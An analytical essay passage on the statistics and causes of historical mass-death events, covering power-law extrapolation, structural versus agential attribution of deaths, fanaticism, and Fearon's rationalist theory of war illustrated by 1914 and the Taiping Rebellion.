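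The other paper, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020), didn't assume how many breaks there were or when they occurred. It found one just before the First World War and another just after the Second in the Correlates of War data. That supports a long peace, but mostly by showing that the decades before it were unusually violent. It also found possible breaks in the 1830s and around 1994. Applying the Cirillo–Taleb transformation usually changed the results little.

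Whether to adjust for population matters more. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no noticeable decline in the severity of wars using raw battle deaths, but does find one after accounting for population growth. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes everyone on Earth is equally likely to add to any war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. That assumption is plainly wrong as a description of what causes wars, but dividing by population makes sense for measuring one person's risk of dying in a war.

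A change around the middle of the twentieth century looks more likely than not. But we know almost nothing about whether the chance of another world war fell, and wars of that size cause most of the deaths. Clauset's constant-rate model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

The newest figures don't settle this either. According to *UCDP* (2026), a release from Uppsala University's conflict data program, organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, and states were involved in 65 conflicts, the most since records began in 1946. *Conflict trends*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo overview that uses the Uppsala data, puts the total above 255,000. It also reports that conflicts between states rose from four to eight in a year, and that deaths in one-sided attacks on civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500, mainly because of Sudan. Nova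 News' *Global conflicts reach 80-year high as civilian deaths surge in 2025* reports that only two years since the Cold War were deadlier: 1994, because of the Rwandan genocide, and 2021, because of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

Even in a year as violent as 2025, a single war, Russia's war in Ukraine, caused 62 percent of battle-related deaths, according to NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026). That war is also a problem for Pinker, who had offered a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of something no longer as likely as in earlier centuries. But at the 2025 rate, conflict would take more than 300 years to kill 1 percent of today's population, so we can infer very little from the year's total about wars on the scale of Steinhardt's list.

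### From one percent to everyone

A power law makes it easy to estimate how often disasters that nobody has seen should happen. On Steinhardt's list, events that kill at least 1 percent of humanity happen about 0.02 times a year, and the frequency falls roughly as 1/r, where r is the share of people killed (a power law with α = 1). Events that kill at least 10 percent should then happen 0.02/10 = 0.002 times a year, or once every 500 years. The chance of such an event over 25 years is about 25 × 0.002 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

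The rule fits the record only roughly. It predicts one event since 1500 that killed 10 percent of humanity, but there were none. It also predicts about 104 events above 0.1 percent, twice the 51 on the looser list, though historians may have missed many of the smaller ones. Still, the Black Death killed about 10 percent of humanity even on Fabiano's low estimate, so a figure for disasters of that size has some historical basis.

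Dividing by ten again gives 0.0002 a year for an event that kills everyone, or about 2 percent a century. There is little reason to believe this number, because the largest toll on the list is 27 percent and the formula has no limit at 100 percent. Strictly, 0.0002 is its rate for events that kill everyone or more than everyone. If we apply Cirillo and Taleb's transformation to the same rule, events that kill 99 percent of people happen once in about 23,000 years instead of once in 5,000, and the rate for complete extinction is zero, because it would need an infinite Z. The two versions nearly agree over the range of recorded tolls, so we can't use history to choose between them.

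The causes may also change as the death toll rises. Killing the last tenth of humanity could be much harder than killing the first tenth, since survivors are more scattered and have had time to react. An epidemic may run short of people to infect, and a war may end when the armies can no longer fight. But a new technology could make extinction far more likely than any estimate extrapolated from past plagues and famines.

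### When one event changes the answer

The same concentration of deaths makes the claim that most of them had structural causes sensitive to how a single event is classified. Without epidemics, which are hard to classify, the strict list has 12 events and 197 million deaths. If all 12 were first classified as mainly structural, reclassifying the Second World War as mainly agential would lower the structural share from 100 percent to 92 percent of events and 64 percent of deaths.

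Someone could also reasonably include the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 and the Mongol conquests and blame both on rulers, which would bring the share below half. The famine narrowly missed the 1 percent threshold, and the conquests missed the list only because they lasted too long.

| Cumulative change | Structural deaths (millions) | All deaths (millions) | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
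| All 12 events structural | 197 | 197 | 100% |
| Second World War agential | 127 | 197 | 64% |
| Great Chinese Famine added as agential | 127 | 226 | 56% |
| Mongol conquests added as agential | 127 | 267 | 48% |

Historians could dispute each of these choices, and dividing the Second World War's deaths by motive would give a result between the first two rows. But the First World War and every listed famine from 1315 to 1911 are still structural in the bottom row. Studying three or four events closely will reveal more about whether "most deaths" had structural causes than classifying dozens of smaller ones.

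Weighting these 12 events by deaths also leaves less evidence than 12 events of equal size would provide. A common measure of this divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is 5.8, so the events carry about as much information as six of equal size.

### What zero in seventeen allows

The claim that no lone agent caused any of these events doesn't depend on death tolls in the same way, but the small sample limits it too. Even if the world hasn't changed, finding no lone-agent case among 17 independent events is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with lone agents causing up to about 16 percent of catastrophes.

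The share that fits the record best is zero, not that limit. Someone who began by treating every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would, after taking the record into account, arrive at an average of 1/19, or about 5 percent.

The limit also depends on which events are counted. It is 22 percent for the 12 events that remain without the epidemics, and 24 percent for the 11 events since 1500. If no lone agent was behind any of the 85 events on the looser list, the limit would drop to 3.5 percent, but many of those events overlapped or helped cause one another, so they amount to fewer than 85 independent cases. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 298 independent events without a lone agent, or about 15,000 years of history at two events per century.

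These limits apply to the share of events. The share of deaths is harder to estimate, because one lone agent who killed as many people as the Black Death would raise lone agents' share of deaths on the strict list from zero to 23 percent.

### Why no record contains an extinction

Extinction would leave nobody to look back at history, so anyone looking back finds that humanity has survived, whether the risk of extinction was tiny or enormous.

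Imagine 1,000 safe worlds, where the chance of human extinction is 1 in 10,000 each year, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it is 1 in 100. After 500 years, about 951 of the safe worlds and 7 of the dangerous ones still have people. Historians on all 958 find no extinction in their past. They can't use this to work out which kind of world they live on, because survivors on either kind would be certain to find the same.

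Their survival might be evidence that their world is safe, since more than 99 percent of the surviving worlds are safe. Philosophers disagree about whether people may use their own survival in this way.

This problem is less severe for disasters that leave many survivors. A plague that kills a quarter of humanity still leaves people to record it, so the historical record gives some evidence of how often such plagues occur.

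The same effect could distort the division between structural and agential causes. Suppose that rivalry and bad institutions produced only disasters that people survived, while lone agents killed everyone whenever they succeeded. Lone agents would then have caused none of the catastrophes in any surviving civilisation's history, even if they had posed most of the danger. For most of human history this is only a logical possibility, because nobody had the means to kill everyone.

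## How can deaths be divided between structures and agents?

Reclassifying the Second World War moves 70 million deaths from structures to agents, but nobody can justify the move without a rule for deciding what caused a death. One possible rule is to assign deaths according to what people intended. Another is to count how many people would have lived if a cause had been absent. A third is to divide the deaths among all the causes that contributed.

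### Intent

Dividing deaths by whether someone intended them works well for the Holocaust, whose organisers meant their victims to die, but badly for policies that kill as a side effect. Mao probably didn't want the deaths in the Great Chinese Famine, so this test would not attribute them to an agent, even though the famine followed from his decisions. A ruler's choices can cause deaths whether or not he foresaw them.

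Intentional killing can also have structural causes. A machine-gunner in 1916 meant to kill the men in front of him, but we can't infer from his intent whether rivalry between the great powers had put him there.

### Removing a cause

Suppose a country falls into a severe crisis just as a fanatical leader takes power. The crisis alone would have killed 1 million people, and the leader would have killed nobody in good times, but together they kill 20 million.

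| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leader | 0 deaths | 1 million deaths |
| Fanatical leader | 0 deaths | 20 million deaths |

Replacing the leader would have saved 19 million of the 20 million people who died, and preventing the crisis would have saved all of them. The two figures add up to 39 million, almost twice the death toll, because 19 million of the deaths required both causes and the test counts them twice.

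The test can also understate an individual's role. If two rival generals were each ready to order the same massacre, removing either one would save nobody, so neither would seem to matter.

Historians also have to decide what would have replaced the missing cause. Replacing a fanatical leader with an equally fanatical deputy would save nobody. Historians have to imagine the replacement, except in a few natural experiments in which chance removed a leader.

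### Sharing out a joint effect

To get shares that add up to 20 million, we have to choose how to divide the 19 million deaths that needed both causes. The usual rule is the Shapley value, which adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause the average number of deaths it adds. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the rule comes from economics, where it was meant to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together.

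If the crisis comes first, it adds 1 million deaths and the leader then adds 19 million. If the leader comes first, he adds none and the crisis then adds 20 million. Averaging over the two orders, the leader's share is (19 + 0)/2 = 9.5 million, and the crisis's share is (1 + 20)/2 = 10.5 million.

For any number of causes N, the share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [Y(S ∪ {i}) − Y(S)]

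Here S runs over every set of causes that leaves out i, |S| is the number of causes in S, and Y(S) is the number of deaths when only those causes are present. *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining how groups of AI agents behave, lists this rule's advantages: the shares add up to the whole effect, and identical contributors get identical shares. But an exact answer requires the outcome for all 2ᴺ combinations of causes. A historian who named ten causes of the Second World War would need death tolls for 1,024 combinations, of which only one actually occurred.

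*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) divides responsibility into three shares, one for each of two causes and a remainder for background factors. A drought or a bacterium could reasonably be counted in that remainder. The method starts by sorting cases into types. In the example, 1 million victims would have died in the crisis under any leader, and the other 19 million died only because both causes were present. Since nobody can tell which type a given victim was, the method averages over the probabilities.

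The even split of the 19 million is a convention rather than a fact about history, and its results depend on how finely someone lists the causes. Suppose the crisis consisted of a lost war and a depression, and that neither would have killed anyone without the other, even under the fanatical leader. With three causes, the leader's share falls to 6.3 million, while the war and the depression get 6.8 million each. The structural share rises from 52.5 percent to 68 percent. If we instead treat the crisis as one cause and divide the agents into a leader and a party that could have added no deaths without each other, the crisis gets 7.3 million of the same 20 million deaths, or 37 percent.

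*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* notes that such numbers may mean little in themselves but can still rank causes. This fits the example, where the crisis, or each part of it, ranks slightly above the leader in all three versions. But the total share of the "structural" causes depends on how the causes are labelled.

### What "mostly" can mean

In the example, nobody would have died without the crisis, and an ordinary leader would have prevented 95 percent of the deaths. It would therefore be right to say that the deaths had mainly structural causes, and also right to say that they had mainly agential ones.

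The claim could mean that most of the deaths would not have happened without some structural cause. That is probably true of nearly every war and famine, even if leaders were just as necessary. The claim could also mean that most of the deaths would have happened whoever was in charge, which is true of only 1 million of the 20 million. The argument from history depends on this second, much stronger claim.

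### Is chaos deadlier than tyranny?

Matthew White, a librarian, concluded that "chaos is deadlier than tyranny", though he had no formal test of causes. He drew on a list of a hundred man-made events, starting with the Persian invasion of Greece in 480 BCE, that each killed at least 300,000 people. He counted soldiers, massacred civilians and famine victims because he wouldn't want to die in any of those ways. About four-fifths of the events were wars, and he judged that more of them came from the breakdown of authority than from its exercise. He told The Christian Science Monitor that there are fewer oppressive dictators than times when a whole culture collapses into decades of civil war.

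White may be right about the number of events, but his case that chaos kills more people is weaker. His examples of tyrants are Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein, with 300,000 deaths each. He compares them with Russia's Time of Troubles (5 million), the Chinese Civil War (7 million) and the Mexican Revolution (1 million). But his own list also has Mao at 40 million and Stalin at 20 million. Those two regimes, neither of which lacked central authority, killed more than four times as many people as his three examples of chaos combined.

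Chaos isn't the same as a structural cause, because warlords make choices and even a tyrant needs institutions that carry out orders. White also distrusted long causal chains. He wrote that the attacks of September 11, 2001 could be traced to the 1953 coup in Iran, but just as easily to the Wright brothers or the opening of the Erie Canal. He mostly declined to make claims about deep causes, and his ranking is therefore a poor basis for them.

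### The case for fanaticism

An essay on ideological fanaticism by David Althaus and co-authors reaches almost the opposite conclusion. By fanaticism they mean a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They found that fanaticism, in the form of totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism, was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They attribute the other two mainly to greed (King Leopold's Congo) and competition between states (the First World War).

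Their list has 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten deadliest account for 181 million, or 68 percent, as expected from a heavy tail. They attributed 174 million deaths (69 percent) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16 percent) to non-fanatical ones. Totalitarian regimes, fanatical or not, accounted for 153 million (60 percent), and democracies for less than 3 percent.

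These percentages don't fit a total of 266 million, since 174 million would be only 65 percent of it. According to a footnote, this part of the analysis covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which total 253 million. The omitted events make little difference, since fanatics' share of the full total would be 65 percent if they caused none of those 13 million deaths and 70 percent if they caused all of them. A larger gap is the roughly 39 million deaths in neither group, since 69 and 16 percent add up to only 85.

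The count of eight fanatical entries out of ten is less stable than the percentages, because the authors split the Second World War into three entries. Merging them would leave six fanatical entries and two others. The next two events on the list would then move into the top ten, so the fanatical count could be anything from six to eight. The authors say their finding would still hold after the merger, because the war, the Taiping Rebellion and the regimes of Stalin and Mao almost certainly killed over 100 million people in total. But 100 million is only 38 percent of 266 million, so a majority depends on the higher estimates or on other events.

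The authors use "major driver" to mean one of the handful of most important causes, and they say that competition and the pursuit of power were present in essentially all atrocities. So the 69 percent is the share of deaths in which fanatical actors took part, and the same deaths can also be attributed to other causes. If each of the 174 million deaths needed both fanaticism and one structural cause, an even split would attribute 87 million deaths to fanaticism, or 34 percent of the 253 million.

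### Why the two readings disagree

White's ten deadliest events show most of the reason.

| Event in White's ranking | Deaths (millions) | In the fanaticism essay's top ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 66 | Yes, as three entries |
| Genghis Khan | 40 | No, before 1800 |
| Mao Zedong | 40 | Yes, without the Great Leap famine |
| Famines in British India | 27 | No, deaths not intentional |
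| Fall of the Ming dynasty | 25 | No, before 1800 |
| Taiping Rebellion | 20 | Yes |
| Joseph Stalin | 20 | Yes |
| Mideast slave trade | 18.5 | No, mostly before 1800 |
| Timur | 17 | No, before 1800 |
| Atlantic slave trade | 16 | No, mostly before 1800 |

Six of White's ten events, with half the deaths, are excluded because they happened before 1800 or because nobody intended the deaths. Althaus and his co-authors count the other four as fanatical. But not all of the excluded events were structural. The 1800 cutoff removes Genghis Khan and Timur, conquerors who led their own armies and are two of the clearest examples of agents who killed on a huge scale but, on most accounts, weren't fanatics.

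The answer also depends on whether one counts events, deaths or deaths as a share of world population. White's conclusion rests mainly on numbers of events, which gives the Mexican Revolution the same weight as the Second World War, while the 69 percent is a share of deaths. When Luke Muehlhauser divided White's tolls by world population, the ranking changed again, and Genghis Khan's conquests moved above the Second World War.

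Counting only civilians changes the total again. In *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, Anderton and Brauer (2019) conservatively estimate that mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900. A count like that would exclude most of the First World War's dead, who were soldiers, and with them much of the best evidence for rivalry between states as a cause.

### Where the Great Leap famine went

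Althaus and his co-authors left out the Great Leap Forward famine, which killed roughly 30 million people, because they judged these deaths to be unintended consequences of "delusional agricultural theories". They included the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, because they think the evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. White attributes 40 million deaths to Mao, a figure that makes sense only if it includes the Great Leap famine. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* also attributes tens of millions of deaths to the Great Leap, and describes the view that Mao's toll easily exceeds Hitler's or Stalin's.

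Leaving out famines doesn't obviously favour the essay's thesis, because the Great Leap was an ideological project. Replying to a reader, one of the essay's authors said that fanatical zealotry had clearly driven it and that including famines would not change the picture much. The numbers only partly support this. Adding 30 million deaths for the Great Leap, 27 million for British India and Steinhardt's very doubtful 22 million for the Chinese famine of 1907 raises the total from 253 million to 332 million. If the Great Leap counts as fanatical, the fanatical share is 61 percent (204/332). If it doesn't, the share is 52 percent (174/332), and another 16 million or so famine deaths from elsewhere would bring it down to half.

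For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another Chinese rebellion of the nineteenth century) and Leopold's Congo, the paper already uses total deaths, including those from starvation and disease. It estimates that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the two rebellions. It uses the totals because records from the period are poor and because the people fighting often caused the hunger on purpose. That is reasonable, but it means that the data can count a peasant who starved in 1862 as a victim of fanaticism but not one who starved in 1960.

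### Why count only intended deaths?

The paper leaves out accidental deaths because deaths that nobody wants, such as those from disease and hunger, should become preventable as technology gives people more control over the world. The deaths that remain will depend on the values of whoever holds power, perhaps with the help of a very capable AI. The paper argues that intentional killing is the best evidence of what people want for its own sake.

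This is a good reason to study fanatics, but it also makes the 69 percent a poor answer to what caused most mass death, because the count excludes many of the deaths that a structural account explains best. The paper also assumes that disasters nobody wants will become preventable, which Krueger and other believers in structural AI risk deny. Better technology doesn't obviously weaken the incentives behind such disasters.

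Some readers objected that the method was circular, since a list of intentional killings was bound to include many by fanatics. One of the authors replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or strategic advantage, and that the top ten includes two such cases. This answers the charge of circularity, but the category of fanaticism may still be too broad. The authors attribute even those two cases partly to fanatical ideas, namely colonial racism and fervent nationalism. When a critic raised the Indonesian massacres of 1965–1966, whose victims were accused communists, the reply was that they were largely due to fanatical anti-communism. If most large killings involve some fanaticism, finding it in the worst ones is less informative.

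### Does ideology only ride along?

Another critic compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. On this view, the Chinese rebels had real grievances, Germany might have gone to war again over its treatment after 1918, and conquest recurs throughout history under whatever ideology is available. The critic made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge, which was useless and self-destructive. The critic preferred to explain the rest by imbalances of power, arguing that the Mongols and the European colonisers killed so many people because nobody could stop them.

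One of the essay's authors replied that costly wars are more likely when rivals are evenly matched, and that the years of American dominance after the Cold War were unusually peaceful. That shows at most that an imbalance of power is not sufficient for mass killing. The author's more direct reply was that the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution plausibly would not have happened without fanaticism. This removal test seems right for those cases, but it is much harder to apply to the Second World War as a whole, because that requires estimating how many people a less ideological German war of revenge would have killed.

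*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) presents an economic model in which groups commit atrocities to gain territory, and a sense of "us" against "them" strengthens that motive. In data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations can't show how many of the killings would have happened without the ideology, but they are evidence against the idea that identity is irrelevant.

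Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, addresses the objection more directly. He studies large, coordinated campaigns that systematically target civilians, which have killed an estimated 80 million to 200 million people since 1900. Some scholars explain these campaigns by the revolutionary goals and hatreds of true believers. Sceptics reply that leaders kill civilians to win wars or keep power, or that ordinary people kill under pressure from superiors and peers.

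Leader Maynard accepts that both strategy and social pressure matter, but he points out that most wars and upheavals pass without a mass killing, so a crisis is rarely enough to cause one. His example is the Ottoman Empire's genocide of its Armenian population in 1915–1917. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia, their enemy in the First World War. But the great majority of Armenians did not, milder measures were available, and other European empires with similar fears about their minorities did not try to annihilate them. He concludes that the war led to genocide because influential Ottomans already believed a particular story about Armenians and the empire's security.

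Ideology interacts with the crisis here in the same way the leader did in the earlier example. All four of Leader Maynard's main cases are mass killings: Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the Guatemalan civil war and the Rwandan genocide. They therefore can't show how often hardliners hold power in a crisis without a massacre following.

He differs from Althaus and his co-authors over what makes an ideology dangerous. He argues that the essential ideas are extreme versions of ordinary ones about security: that certain civilians are a threat, that they are guilty of crimes, that killing them is a soldier's duty and that there is no alternative. People who would never join a fanatical movement can accept such ideas in wartime. His clearest case is the Allied bombing campaign, which democracies carried out.

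Leader Maynard also argues that an ideology can influence people who don't believe in it. Once it shapes an organisation's rules and promotions, a sceptical official may go along with a massacre to protect their career, and the ideology still determines whom that official helps to kill. The official is responding to an institution and its incentives, which is a structural cause, but the leaders who built that institution around the ideology were acting on their own aims. The result of the removal test would then depend on timing, because removing those leaders early might prevent the killing, while removing them after thousands of officials have adapted might change very little.

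## Do wars come from competition between states?

To judge whether a war would have happened under other leaders, we usually have to guess what those leaders would have done. For wars between states, political scientists have a theory that makes the guess less arbitrary. It explains war by the position states are in, without considering their leaders' characters. Whether the theory is right matters a lot, because the two world wars account for 90 million of the 105 million war deaths on Steinhardt's strict list.

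### The security dilemma

No world government enforces agreements between states. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a ruler rather than disorder. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that, as a result, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but it could use the same ships to seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British believed it was meant for use against them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

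Fear of this kind can keep states from getting something they all want. Jervis borrows Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that another will chase a rabbit does better to chase one himself, so suspicion alone can lose them the stag. In the same way, states that would all like to disarm may keep their weapons.

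The trap is worse when a state would lose more by trusting the wrong neighbour. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea let Britain wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and couldn't wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objects that none of this explains why states fight, because frightened states can still negotiate. Both sides know that a war will kill people and use up money, so they should prefer a deal that gives each side roughly what it would have got from the war, without those losses.

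### Why there is always a better deal

Suppose two states dispute $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

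p − c_A and p + c_B

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal whenever war costs anything, even if neither state is peace-loving. The result assumes that the states can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling with its own survival. Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception to the second assumption.

Wars happen anyway, and Fearon looks for reasons that would apply even to rational leaders. One is private information. If each side is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a motive to bluff or to hide its strength. In 1904 the Russians thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at even. The Japanese government couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because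 mere assurances about its army would not have been believable and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

States may also fight because the stakes can't be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and only one could have it. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can add money, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts. Spain would not have accepted alternating kings, but the obstacle was domestic politics. *War as a Commitment Problem* argues that indivisible stakes are really a problem of enforcement. Two claimants could draw lots at the odds a war would give them, but nothing would make the loser accept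 the result.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The theory centers on enforcement, because a lack of it can cause war even between states that understand each other perfectly. For example, two states might divide a prize worth 1 in each of five periods while one of them declines. If the declining state fights now, it can expect to win 0.4 of the prize in every period, with a one-off loss of 0.1, so war yields 5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.9. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1, because its rival can give it the whole prize today but will be strong enough to take everything from the second period on, so it fights.

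Suppose war also costs the rival 0.1. The payoffs over the five periods are then:

| | Declining state | Rising state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Peace, with no way to bind the rising state | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| An enforceable 40–60 split | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Both states would be better off with the enforceable split than with war. The rising state would willingly promise that split, but both know it would have every reason to break the promise a period later. In Fearon's account, the declining state is afraid of the peace terms it will have to accept later, not of being attacked.

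A smaller shift in power would not have this effect. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 40 to 30 percent, its threat to fight in the second period would still be worth 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.1. With the 1 it gets today, peace would yield 2.1 and beat war. If its chance fell to 20 percent, peace would yield 1.7 and it would fight. The dividing line is 25 percent. Fearon's own version has no final period, and in it the declining state attacks when

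δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight each period carries relative to the one before.

The rising state could also prevent war by borrowing against its future gains to pay the declining state another 0.9 today. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* adds a bond market to the model and finds that higher borrowing costs make war more likely. Data on pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 support this.

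Large first-strike advantages create a similar problem. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Disputes over territory that is itself a source of power also create this kind of problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to extract more concessions, and the Winter War followed.

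This cause is fully structural. Nobody in the five-period example wants war for its own sake, and giving the rising state a kinder ruler would not help much, since that ruler couldn't bind their successors. But the mechanism applies less widely than it seems to. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a state won't try to gain power by arming if its rivals can see it doing so, because it will expect them to attack. War then requires some uncertainty about whether the state is arming. A state whose power comes from a growing population and new factories can't hold back as easily.

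### July 1914

The First World War is the standard test. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". German fear of Russia fits the model closely. German leaders saw Russian military power growing year by year. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its support for Slav peoples threatened to break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

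Alliances and mobilisation plans are the last part of the structural explanation. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia with German backing, Russia supported Serbia, France supported Russia, and Britain supported France. Leaders believed that striking first gave an advantage, so a few military preparations were enough to commit both sides to war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant during the crisis that for Germany "mobilization means war".

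Private information also made war harder to avoid. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because Berlin expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Bethmann also hid how strongly Germany backed Austria, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. The historian Luigi Albertini concluded that by 27 July Bethmann was only pretending to work for peace, to "throw dust in the eyes" of the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey. Grey may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

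Other historians put more weight on the choices of particular men. Fritz Fischer and his followers hold that Germany wanted the war. Konrad Jarausch describes Bethmann as taking a calculated risk, hoping the war would stay limited. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, stresses honour and anger. He writes that the Austrian emperor, Franz Josef, and his chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, took the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo as a challenge that diplomacy couldn't settle, and wanted war whatever the consequences. The Kaiser saw himself as Franz Josef's second in a duel. Once the fighting began, Conrad sent most of his forces against Serbia, although Russia was the main threat to Austria-Hungary, which is hard to explain if he was driven by fear of Russian power.

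Fearon concedes part of this. The great powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace, so belief in the advantage of striking first can't explain why war broke out when it did. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's point that first-strike advantages became a concern only late in the crisis. German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands, which suggests that they feared Russian growth enough to risk a general war, but not enough to seek one.

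A more cautious chancellor in Berlin, or a different chief of staff in Vienna, could probably have ended the July crisis without a general war. The fear of Russia would have remained, and another crisis might have had the same result. *War Is in the Error Term* treats this kind of contingency as normal. It argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, rivalry affected how likely war was in 1914, but a few men's decisions determined whether it happened. The war's 20 million deaths probably required a structural cause, but we can't say they would have happened whoever was in charge.

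### The Taiping Rebellion

Fearon built his model for two governments, each able to choose between fighting and settling, but civil wars often start with only one government. The Taiping Rebellion grew out of a religious movement led by Hong Xiuquan, who had failed China's civil service examinations and came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers rose against the Qing dynasty around 1850, captured Nanjing in 1853 and ruled from there until Qing forces retook it in 1864.

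The commitment problem helps explain why the war lasted so long. In a dispute between subjects, the state can enforce a settlement, but here the state was one of the parties. Rebels who laid down their arms in return for a pardon would have had to trust the dynasty to honour it once they were defenceless. Private information is a weaker explanation, because after ten years of fighting each side had learned much about the other's strength.

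The model explains much less about how the war began. It starts with two armed parties and something to divide, but the Taiping became a party only because Hong persuaded people to follow him. His beliefs also made the stakes hard to divide, since he thought God had sent him to rule China and so had little reason to settle for a province. This supports Althaus and his co-authors, who counted the rebellion as fanatical.

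Still, China would not have been peaceful without Hong. Hunger had already caused unrest, and the Dungan Revolt broke out in the same period without him. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites research showing that states with weak political institutions are particularly prone to civil war, and the Qing state was weak. A large rebellion was therefore likely, but one that killed at least 20 million people was not, so this case, like 1914, needed both kinds of cause.

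### How often do shifts in power lead to war?

The most famous count comes from a Harvard project led by the political scientist Graham Allison. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The trap is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's fear of it, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, objects that the definitions are unclear, that the analysis leaves out other causes, and that the choice of cases biases the result.

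*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) uses two stated criteria to select pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945. One state's economic output had to have changed by at least 20 percent relative to the other's over about a decade, and the declining state had to see the other as its main enemy in the region. War followed in 10 of the 12 cases. The declining state started the war in six cases, as Fearon's model predicts, and the rising state did in four.

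Eight of those ten cases come from the two world wars, and three of the eight are Germany's decision in 1914. Lee classes Germany as declining relative to Russia but rising relative to France and Britain, so the same decision counts once for the theory of preventive war and twice against it. He also has no comparison group of rivals whose relative power stayed stable, so we can't tell from his figures whether shifts in power made war more likely.

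Lee's main finding is that declining states were more likely to attack if they had a plan to win quickly by outflanking or breaking through the enemy's lines. States with such a plan attacked in all five cases, while those that could expect only a long war of attrition attacked in one case out of seven. Lee traces the better plans to good intelligence and talented strategists, so his explanation depends partly on particular people.

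Broader statistical studies disagree about whether the preventive motive makes war more likely. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) found that the motive was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) points out that a leader deciding whether to attack cares about future power, which nobody can observe directly. It estimates how strong a state could expect its rival to become, and finds that states are more likely to attack rivals whose future chances of victory are improving. This is closer to what the theory predicts and makes a real effect more plausible, but it doesn't show how many wars would have been avoided if the balance of power had not shifted.

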